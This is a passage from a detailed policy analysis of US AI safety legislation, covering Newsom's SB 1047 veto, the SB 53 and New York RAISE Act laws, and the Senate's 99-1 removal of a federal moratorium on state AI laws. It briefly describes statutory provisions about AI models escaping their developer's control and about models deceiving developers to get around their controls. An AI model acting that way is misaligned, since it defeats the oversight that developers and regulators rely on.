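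The coalition in favour was also broad. It included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Center for AI Safety and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Mark Hamill and J.J. Abrams were among the Hollywood figures who signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill. Elon Musk publicly backed it too, despite being on terrible terms with Wiener, whom he had called an "utter scumbag". Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that some employees of leading AI companies told Newsom the bill's requirements were "feasible and appropriate".

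Most polls showed support for the bill, but groups with a stake in it commissioned them. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants more regulation, found about 70% of Californians in favour and 13% against in late August, after a question that mentioned safety tests and liability for catastrophes. The state's Chamber of Commerce found 28% in favour and 46% against, after a question that mentioned a new state agency and heavy fines for small start-ups. Probably few of those polled knew much about SB 1047 beforehand, so their answers reflect the wording more than how voters would have judged Newsom's decision. The Pew Research Center, which had no stake in the bill, had found in 2023 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A governor could easily have concluded that such general unease would decide few votes.

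### What Newsom said

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His other main objection was that the bill ignored how people used a model. A large model answering routine customer questions would face strict standards, while a small one making important decisions with sensitive data would face none. Newsom also wanted rules to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

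In his veto message, Newsom accepted much of the case for safeguards. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that the state might need to act without Congress. He said he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month. He also announced that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, would help lead work on new guardrails.

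The objection about size is reasonable, because training compute is a crude measure of danger and gets cruder as training gets cheaper. But the bill used high thresholds to spare small companies, and regulators can find a few large developers much more easily than thousands of small ones. The objection about use fits the bill's purpose poorly. If a general model can help someone build a biological weapon, regulating how hospitals or banks use that model will not prevent it.

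Addressing the two objections would also require opposite changes to the bill. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, made a similar criticism on the blog thezvi, arguing that a bill covering more models would have been more likely to be vetoed.

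Before the veto, Newsom had stressed different concerns. At a technology conference on 17 September, he said of California's position in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that" (Bloomberg, 2024). According to the law firm Covington & Burling, he also worried that the bill would have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. That worry is hard to reconcile with his later complaint that the bill left small models alone.

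### Pressure, ambition or conviction

Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blames an industry pressure campaign, and there is circumstantial evidence for this. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of Newsom. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reports that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. Newsom told the paper that decisions on bills like this can depend on "who the last person on the call was". Wiener says the governor's office never engaged with his office while the bill was in the legislature. By contrast, when Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks that same weekend, he said he had offered its backers several amendments. He could have asked for a different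 size threshold in SB 1047 if that was his objection.

But industry opposition did not always lead Newsom to veto a bill. In the same session, he signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of trade groups representing Meta and Google. In 2022, he had signed a children's privacy law that the industry then challenged in court. Conway's financial ties were also mixed, since he had supported both Wiener and Newsom and reportedly held stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Facebook together reported spending nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of 2024, but that covered dozens of other policies too.

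Newsom's presidential hopes are a weaker explanation on their own. They would give him a reason to avoid offending rich donors, but also a reason to sign a bill that polled well and had Hollywood's support. They explain the veto only if he thought donors mattered more than voters, which is a version of the argument about industry pressure. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested a simpler political motive to KQED: officials who couldn't judge the technical claims heard many people call the bill dangerous and chose the safer course.

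Honest disagreement with the bill deserves more weight as a reason for the veto than the bill's supporters gave it. Mozilla, some Stanford academics and several Democrats with no general hostility to regulation disliked the bill, and Anthropic was unsure about parts of it even after the amendments. Newsom may well have believed that it was better to regulate AI by how it is used. Mowshowitz noted that Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, believed the governor when he said he wanted to regulate AI in future. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Newsom did so a year later by signing SB 53, another Wiener bill aimed at large developers. The focus on large developers is therefore unlikely to have been decisive in 2024, but it remains unclear whether he objected to SB 1047's stricter demands or to the trouble they caused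 him with the industry.

Newsom probably vetoed the bill out of both conviction and political pressure. He has long admired the technology industry, and he began the argument in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, told the Los Angeles Times that a healthy technology sector was critical to paying for the state's social safety net. A governor who believes this has reason to be careful even without lobbying. The bill's opponents then gave him specific fears about open source and companies leaving the state, and the letters from Pelosi and her colleagues made a veto easier to defend within his own party.

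This kind of influence matters for the closing-window argument because it grows with the industry's share of the economy, even if companies spend nothing on politics. California's dependence on AI revenue in 2024 was a mild case of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Records of Newsom's calls and meetings in September would help separate these explanations by showing who reached him and when. Staff memos or drafts of the veto message would show whether the objection about size came before or after the decision. It would also help to know whether any company privately threatened to leave the state or withhold donations. None of this is public, and California's lobbying reports don't show how much a company spent on a single bill or what its lobbyists told the governor.

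### The override that never came

As in Congress, overriding a veto in California takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024) lists the Senate requirement as 27 votes, and SB 1047 had just received 30 there. The Assembly would have needed 54 votes, six more than the bill had received, and 15 members had not voted. An override was therefore numerically possible, but no one attempted it, and the official record ends with the veto awaiting consideration.

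The legislature did not override the veto, which is less surprising than it looks from the vote margins in August. California legislators almost never override a governor, and Democrats who did so would have been publicly defying the leader of their own party, who also decides whether to sign their other bills. Some may have voted for SB 1047 more freely because they expected a veto, so the margins probably overstate how many members would have fought for the bill.

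The industry's opponents of SB 1047 lost every floor vote but won because the governor agreed with them or found it convenient to side with them. This shows how much a single veto point can matter, but it is much weaker evidence that the industry's power to block bills was growing. The big increases in AI lobbying had barely begun and the AI super PACs did not yet exist, so the companies stopped a major safeguard with the influence Silicon Valley already had. If the window was closing, later bills should have fared worse, either failing earlier or passing only after their sponsors had removed much more.

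## What AI safety laws did states pass after the veto, and how strict are they?

Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, which dealt with the most capable AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the new law as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois later adopted a transparency law.

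The California and New York laws make large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. SB 1047 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, but neither law does this. New York's legislature passed such a ban, but it was removed in negotiations with Governor Hochul.

### What the experts told Newsom

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise him on guardrails: Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), in June 2025. The group took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose more about their models and safety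 practices and outsiders could check the disclosures. It also recommended whistleblower protections, an incident reporting system, and thresholds that governments could revise as the technology changed.

Newsom had said in 2024 that regulation must rest on evidence. The working group answered that evidence includes history, modelling and simulation as well as harm that has already happened. It wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The group also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation, and Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out a need for them.

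The working group made its own case for acting early, concluding that early "policy windows" matter because first decisions are hard to undo. It cited the internet, whose designers made technical choices that persisted long after the security risks became clear. Its other examples are closer to the closing-window argument. Tobacco companies, for example, suppressed independent research, which weakened states' attempts to protect consumers. Bommasani and colleagues added that they did not assume AI companies had the same motives.

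### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models' weights and respond to incidents. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

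A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

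Much of this follows the working group's advice. As the group recommended, developers must report incidents and members of the public may report them. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation, and it requires a state department to advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions of who is covered.

Outside checks are where SB 53 departs most from the advice. Bommasani and colleagues had called third-party evaluation a key instrument, but the final law requires no audits. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had chosen that late date to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

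The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), attributes this and many other cuts to a wish "to address opposition concerns". The amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered by issuing regulations. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds something alarming has less protection than an employee. Cities and counties lost the right to pass new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

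The committee did not record which opponent had asked for which cut. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill even after the amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said they would drop their opposition only after further changes. They said a $1 million fine was excessive for what could be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

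These three groups also complained that the revenue threshold would miss small developers of dangerous models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. The complaint had merit, and the working group had also warned against thresholds based on company size. But raising the threshold to $500 million, a change meant to satisfy opponents, had made this problem worse. Wiener had faced the same contradictory demands over SB 1047.

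Anthropic supported SB 53 more firmly than it had supported SB 1047. In its letter to the committee, it welcomed the absence of "prescriptive technical mandates" and said the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. This could suggest that the bill demanded little. But Anthropic also gave a good reason for writing existing practice into law: competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

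The Senate approved the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It had approved the much stricter SB 1047 by 30 to 9. The cuts therefore made almost no difference in the Senate, where Wiener already had the votes. The governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53.

### How New York's RAISE Act changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California's was still considering SB 53. The RAISE Act's main sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. An AI super PAC later campaigned against Bores.

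The version they passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Before releasing a model, a large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have seen an almost unredacted copy of the protocol and asked a court to stop violations.

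New York's legislators had already dropped some provisions by then. Bommasani and colleagues listed the state among those considering annual third-party audits, but the bill that passed did not require them. California's committee said RAISE included whistleblower protections, apparently because it was working from an earlier draft, but the final bill left those out too.

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that Hochul took almost all the time she had to decide on the bill. She signed it on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would then pass agreed changes, as New York governors can do. These changes are called chapter amendments, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes their passage as a condition of her approval. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls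 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

The last-minute negotiations replaced much of the text with California's, while keeping several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, as recorded in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). A comparison of the original with the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows these main changes:

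- The ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk is gone. So is the general duty to put safeguards in place, although developers must still follow their own published frameworks.
- Developers no longer have to keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests.
- The main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, where the original covered those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.
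- The law no longer covers cheaper models that a developer makes by training them on a frontier model's output.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The attorney general's express power to seek court orders is gone.
- The definition of a catastrophe now starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so it covers somewhat smaller disasters than before.
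- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the law, write rules and publish yearly reports from 2028.
- Large developers must register with that office, disclose their main owners and pay its costs.

Hochul asked for closer alignment with California and got it in a single package of changes, so it is hard to trace any one change to a particular company. She accepted the new office, which went beyond what California had, and the legislature's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of the remaining differences from SB 53 "a marked departure".

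### The four texts compared

The entries below come from the enrolled text of SB 1047, the final text of SB 53, and New York's law before and after the chapter amendments.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100m in training compute, and some costly fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500m in revenue | Developers that spent over $100m on compute for frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
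| Duties before release | Safety protocol, shutdown ability and testing; no release at unreasonable risk | Framework, and risk summaries published by the time of release; no release ban | Safety protocol, safeguards and test records; no release at unreasonable risk | Same as SB 53, plus registration |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
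| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages, fines and court orders | Attorney general can seek fines; whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | Attorney general can seek fines and court orders; no new right for private parties to sue | Attorney general can seek fines; no new right for private parties to sue |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |
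| Start date | Never; fines would have begun in 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The two laws that passed are much weaker than SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of SB 53. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

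The row on incident reporting makes the new laws look closer to SB 1047 than they are, because the definition of an incident also changed. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have made developers report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a theft counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a company's most dangerous model, the company would have no duty under these provisions to tell the state until someone was hurt, which defeats much of the purpose of a fast deadline. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls even if nobody has been hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

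SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because the state can fine a large developer for publishing no framework, misleading the public or breaking its own framework, even if there has been no harm or imminent threat. These small fines may affect behaviour more than large ones would, because the state can impose them without waiting for a disaster.

In California, each developer writes the framework it must obey. It can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and justifies the change. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical frameworks, so the same is true in New York. Much of the laws' strictness therefore depends on what companies are willing to promise, and on whether embarrassment stops them from promising less later.

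### Whether the laws are lasting

Colorado passed a broad AI law before either state did. Its 2024 AI Act is mainly about discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, and it imposed a duty of care on developers and users of AI systems that help make important decisions about people. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February 2026 to the end of June. A distant start date may make a bill easier to pass, but it also gives opponents another legislative session to change it.

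New York's law has the same vulnerability. The original RAISE Act was due to take effect around 19 March 2026, so the stricter version may have formally been in force for about a week before Hochul signed the amendments. The amended law takes effect more than nine months later. As of late October 2026, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still listed the starting date as 1 January 2027.

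SB 53 is therefore the only one of these two frontier laws that has been in effect for any length of time, and outsiders can see little of how it has worked. They can read the frameworks and risk summaries that developers publish, but incident reports, whistleblower reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The state's yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports don't begin until January 2027 and will not identify companies. Until then, a lack of public incident reports is poor evidence that companies are safe or compliant.

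How far the state laws apply also depends on Congress. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Both states let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard, but only if that standard is at least roughly as strict as the state's.

### An open window or a low ceiling

Within a year of vetoing SB 1047, California's governor signed a law on the same subject from the same senator, and another large state followed within three months. This counts against a simple version of the closing-window argument. No state had a law specifically on frontier AI safety before September 2025, so these laws, however modest, raised the legal minimum from nothing.

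The other reading is that supporters could win only what their opponents would tolerate. The bills that followed SB 1047 became law only after losing much more, as the closing-window argument predicts. SB 53 started out milder than SB 1047, then lost its audits, its broader coverage and most of its maximum fine. RAISE lost its release ban after both chambers had passed the bill.

Opposition was one reason the laws were mild, and the immature science of testing AI models was another. The working group preferred disclosure partly because legislators can hardly write detailed safety standards that experts do not yet know how to define. This is a good explanation for the lack of technical requirements in SB 53, but it does not explain why the bill lost its audits, which fitted the experts' advice, or why the fines fell by 90%. Those cuts are the best evidence in either state that opponents limited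 how strict the laws could be.

But the limits on these laws don't show that strict rules were becoming harder to enact. New York's legislature passed a release ban and penalties of up to $30 million nine months after Newsom's veto, so legislators there were still willing to vote for strict rules. In both states, supporters had to settle for less when they needed the governor's approval, as they had in California in 2024. That pattern fits a constant obstacle at the governor's stage better than a rapid growth in opponents' power to block bills. However, two states over about 18 months are too little evidence to settle the question, and governors may give way to pressure well before a bill reaches them.

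California's law also helped limit how strict laws elsewhere became. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and Hochul then used it to replace stricter language that New York's legislature had already approved. Companies benefit from similar rules in every state, and Bommasani and colleagues had recommended harmonising them. But if the first law is weak, pressure for consistency can make later laws weak too. This counts against the view that passing something early is always better than waiting, because early laws can lock in low standards as well as high ones.

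Supporters of disclosure laws reply that these laws can be a base for stronger ones. Legislators can compare published frameworks, incident reports show where the rules are failing, and an agency that handles this information gains the expertise to regulate. The legislature also wrote into SB 53 that smaller developers may need further legislation. Adding an audit requirement to an existing reporting system is easier than creating both at once.

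New York has a stronger legal basis than California for tightening its rules. Its new office can require additional reporting and publication without another bill, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of who is covered. Restoring New York's release ban or raising its fines would still take new legislation.

In May 2026, less than two months after Hochul signed the amendments, Gounardes tried to build on the law by introducing the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10373* (2026), which would have third parties verify that developers comply. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day he introduced it. The bill shows that supporters wanted more than disclosure, but it is still far from becoming law. A vote on outside verification would be a good test of the reply, because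 both states had considered that safeguard and then dropped it.

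## How did the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws lose 99 to 1 in the Senate?

While California and New York were still debating their frontier AI laws in mid-2025, Congress came close to making such laws unenforceable for ten years. In May the House of Representatives passed a moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Two days before that vote, a milder version had a real chance of passing, but it lost because a handful of Republicans sided with a united Democratic minority. Most other Republicans turned against the moratorium only when they could no longer save it.

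### A clause in a thousand-page bill

The moratorium first appeared in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), a draft of the committee's part of the budget bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last category covered any process based on statistics or data analysis that produced a score, classification or recommendation to influence a human decision. States could have kept laws whose main purpose was to help people deploy AI, and general laws that treated AI like other technology with a similar function. The draft contained no federal safeguards to replace the state ones.

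The committee approved the text 29 to 24 along party lines, according to the National Law Review. IAPP reported that before the full House voted, Republicans added an exception for laws with criminal penalties and limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce". The second change made little difference, since nearly all commercial AI crosses state lines. The House passed the whole bill 215 to 214 on 22 May.

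That result is poor evidence of support for the moratorium, because members were voting on a huge package of tax and spending changes. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) located the ban on page 277 of 1,038 and noted in June that more members of Congress were becoming aware of it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban. The votes against the bill are equally poor evidence of opposition to the ban, since Democrats had many other reasons to reject the bill.

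### Which laws the ban would have reached

*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concluded that the ban would curb frontier AI laws like SB 1047 and the RAISE Act because they set design, documentation or performance requirements. The ban would almost certainly have blocked SB 53 too, because a duty to publish a safety framework is a documentation requirement.

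Most existing state laws dealt with more ordinary harms. Haykel thought the ban would probably void an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and a Utah law on telling consumers when they are dealing with AI. A Texas privacy law was at some risk because it lets people opt out of automated profiling. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed 17 states with similar opt-out rights. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, she also named laws that let victims sue over sexual deepfakes, rules on deepfakes in political advertising, and bans on rent-setting algorithms. She thought the ban might cover Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from imitation.

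Even the ban's critics disagreed about which state laws it would block. Haykel considered a New Hampshire law on state agencies' use of AI fairly safe, while Cantwell expected the ban to block such laws wherever an agency bought a commercial system. The ban's unclear scope hurt it politically because it gave groups with no interest in frontier AI a reason to fear for laws they cared about.

### A way around the 60-vote rule

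Republicans held 53 Senate seats, seven short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills, so they used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills by a simple majority. The Byrd rule excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget from these bills, unless 60 senators vote to keep them. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions qualify. Fortune (2025) reported that even Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator who wanted a single national rule, doubted in May that the House's ban could get through Senate procedure.

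The House's blanket ban on state AI laws would probably have broken the Byrd rule, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), whereas a ban tied to federal spending was more likely to get a favourable ruling. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His version, released on 5 June, would have added $500 million to a programme that helps states extend broadband internet and had already committed $42.45 billion to them. States that wanted the new money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

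The parliamentarian approved Cruz's approach on the weekend of 21 June, then reopened her review because it was unclear how much money was at stake. Cruz said only the new $500 million depended on the ban. But Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, found that the text would let the Commerce Department take back a state's entire broadband grant, and that AI companies could probably sue to stop states enforcing their laws. By 27 June the parliamentarian had ruled that the ban could stay only if its conditions applied to the new money alone, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

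Bullock (2025) concluded that under Cruz's revised wording, a state could now avoid the ban by refusing the new money, but a state that took it and later enforced an AI law could still lose all its broadband funding.

This revision made the moratorium much less useful for blocking frontier safeguards. The new money was about 1% of the programme, or roughly $10 million for an average state. Bullock noted that rich states that wanted to regulate, such as California and New York, could turn it down, while poorer rural states might accept it. California and New York were also the closest to passing frontier laws, so the version that reached the Senate floor might have left SB 53 and the RAISE Act untouched while stopping rural states from protecting their residents against deepfakes.

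### Who wanted the moratorium

The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it. Before the moratorium was proposed, OpenAI, Meta and Google had argued that state rules would hold AI back (Insurance Journal, 2025). Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and Dario Amodei argued publicly against it in June.

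The moratorium had support well beyond AI developers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a list from Cruz's side of the committee, includes the US Chamber of Commerce, manufacturers, retailers, a start-up group and the conservative Club for Growth. Retailers mostly use AI rather than build it, but many state laws regulate users too. Supporters commonly argued that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small companies. Haykel accepted that a national rule could reduce those costs, but objected that this proposal removed state protections without replacing them.

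### Who opposed it, and why

State officials had the most obvious reason to object, since the ban would have reduced their power. On 26 June, associations representing states, cities and counties sent congressional leaders a joint letter opposing the ban, published by NASCIO (2025), which represents state technology chiefs. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators also protested. Attorneys general enforce many state AI laws, so the ban would have prevented them from bringing some cases.

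A letter from 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, probably mattered more. The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of Trump's bill but wrote that the moratorium "threatens to undo all the work states have done" to protect people from misuse of AI. Republican senators could therefore oppose the moratorium without appearing to oppose the president. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) lists the signatories' states. All but Georgia had two Republican senators, so 32 of the Senate's 53 Republicans, including Majority Leader John Thune, came from a state whose governor had signed.

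Child-safety groups feared losing state rules on chatbots and social media. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, said the ban would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity", according to PBS. Musicians wanted to keep their right to sue over imitations of their voices. They had influence with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, where the music industry is important and the ELVIS Act is law.

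Unions worried about automation and surveillance at work. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collects statements from dockworkers, who objected to a ban on state laws protecting workers from automation, and from transport unions, which warned about safety. It also quotes Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, Trump allies who distrust large technology companies. The Texas Tribune (2025) described a rare alliance between Democrats and hardline Republicans.

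Few of these groups were worried about losing control of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation does work on frontier risks, but its public objection to the final compromise concerned child-safety laws and the ELVIS Act. Haykel's paper mentions frontier laws only briefly before turning to hiring, privacy, children and other subjects. Emphasizing other laws was sensible lobbying, because senators already wanted to protect them. It also meant that frontier safeguards survived with the help of people who might not defend them separately.

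### The deal that lasted a day

Cruz's best chance was to exempt the laws that mattered most to his Republican critics, beginning with Blackburn. She objected to the terms of the ban more than to the idea of one. Axios (2025) reported on 26 June that she had privately proposed a two-year pause that would exempt existing state AI laws, civil lawsuits and rules on children's online safety.

On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a five-year moratorium. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* lists new exemptions for state laws on deceptive business practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and people's rights over their own image. These laws would be exempt only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

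| Version | Length | How it would bind states | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, May | 10 years | Direct ban | Laws that help people deploy AI; general laws that treat AI like similar technology |
| House bill, 22 May | 10 years | Direct ban | The same, plus laws with criminal penalties |
| Senate committee, 5 June | 10 years | Condition on broadband money | As in the House committee's version |
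| Senate revision, late June | 10 years | Only if a state takes some of the new $500m | As before |
| Cruz–Blackburn, 29 June | 5 years | Only if a state takes some of the new $500m | Adds child safety, deceptive practices and personal likeness, subject to the burden test |

The burden test undermined the deal. Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that same evening that the ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI, so a court could easily find its burden disproportionate. They thought the exemptions would most likely fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the compromise as simply naming some of the general laws that would remain valid. The critics had the better argument, because a law written specifically against AI imitation is hard to describe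 as general.

A coalition of more than 130 organisations attacked the new text. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, considered it worse than the ten-year version in one respect, because it could also block common-law claims, such as negligence, when they burdened AI companies too much. Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to strike the whole moratorium.

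### How to read the vote

The Senate took up the amendment to remove the moratorium during an all-night session on the budget bill. According to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025), Cruz spoke about AI at 4:04 a.m., voting began at 4:09, and the amendment passed at 4:24. Cruz urged his colleagues to support the amendment and voted for it himself. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

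Blackburn and Cantwell needed only 51 votes to pass their amendment. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats and were united against the ban, so they needed four Republicans. With only three, the vote would have tied at 50 to 50 and the amendment would have failed, as three others did in the same session. The Markup (2025) describes the Republican rebellion as small but sufficient. When the deal collapsed, the remaining Republicans had little reason to defend a losing provision against their own governors and bereaved parents.

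Republican leaders also had to protect the rest of the bill. The Washington Times (2025) reported that they were still short of the votes to pass it that morning. It passed 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. One more Republican defection would have defeated it, so leaders could not risk losing a senator over AI policy.

Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Cruz had an interest in making the defeat look accidental, but IAPP also saw momentum behind the compromise until Blackburn withdrew her support. "Easily" is probably an exaggeration, because Cruz could lose no more than three Republicans if all Democrats voted to strike.

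In a November 2025 report, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, blamed the defeat on poor drafting and the awkward changes needed to satisfy budget rules, and warned against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition to a ban on state laws. This seems mostly right. About half the Senate, made up of the Democrats and a small group of Republicans, probably opposed the moratorium firmly. Even some of those opponents might have accepted preemption as part of a national law. Cantwell said after the vote that the Senate now had time to write a national framework, and Blackburn had named the federal laws she wanted passed first.

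Senators who had been ready to support the ban that weekend did not want to go on record for it once it was going to lose. They evidently thought a vote for it would be hard to explain at home, even though the White House and some of the country's richest companies supported it.

### The defence bill

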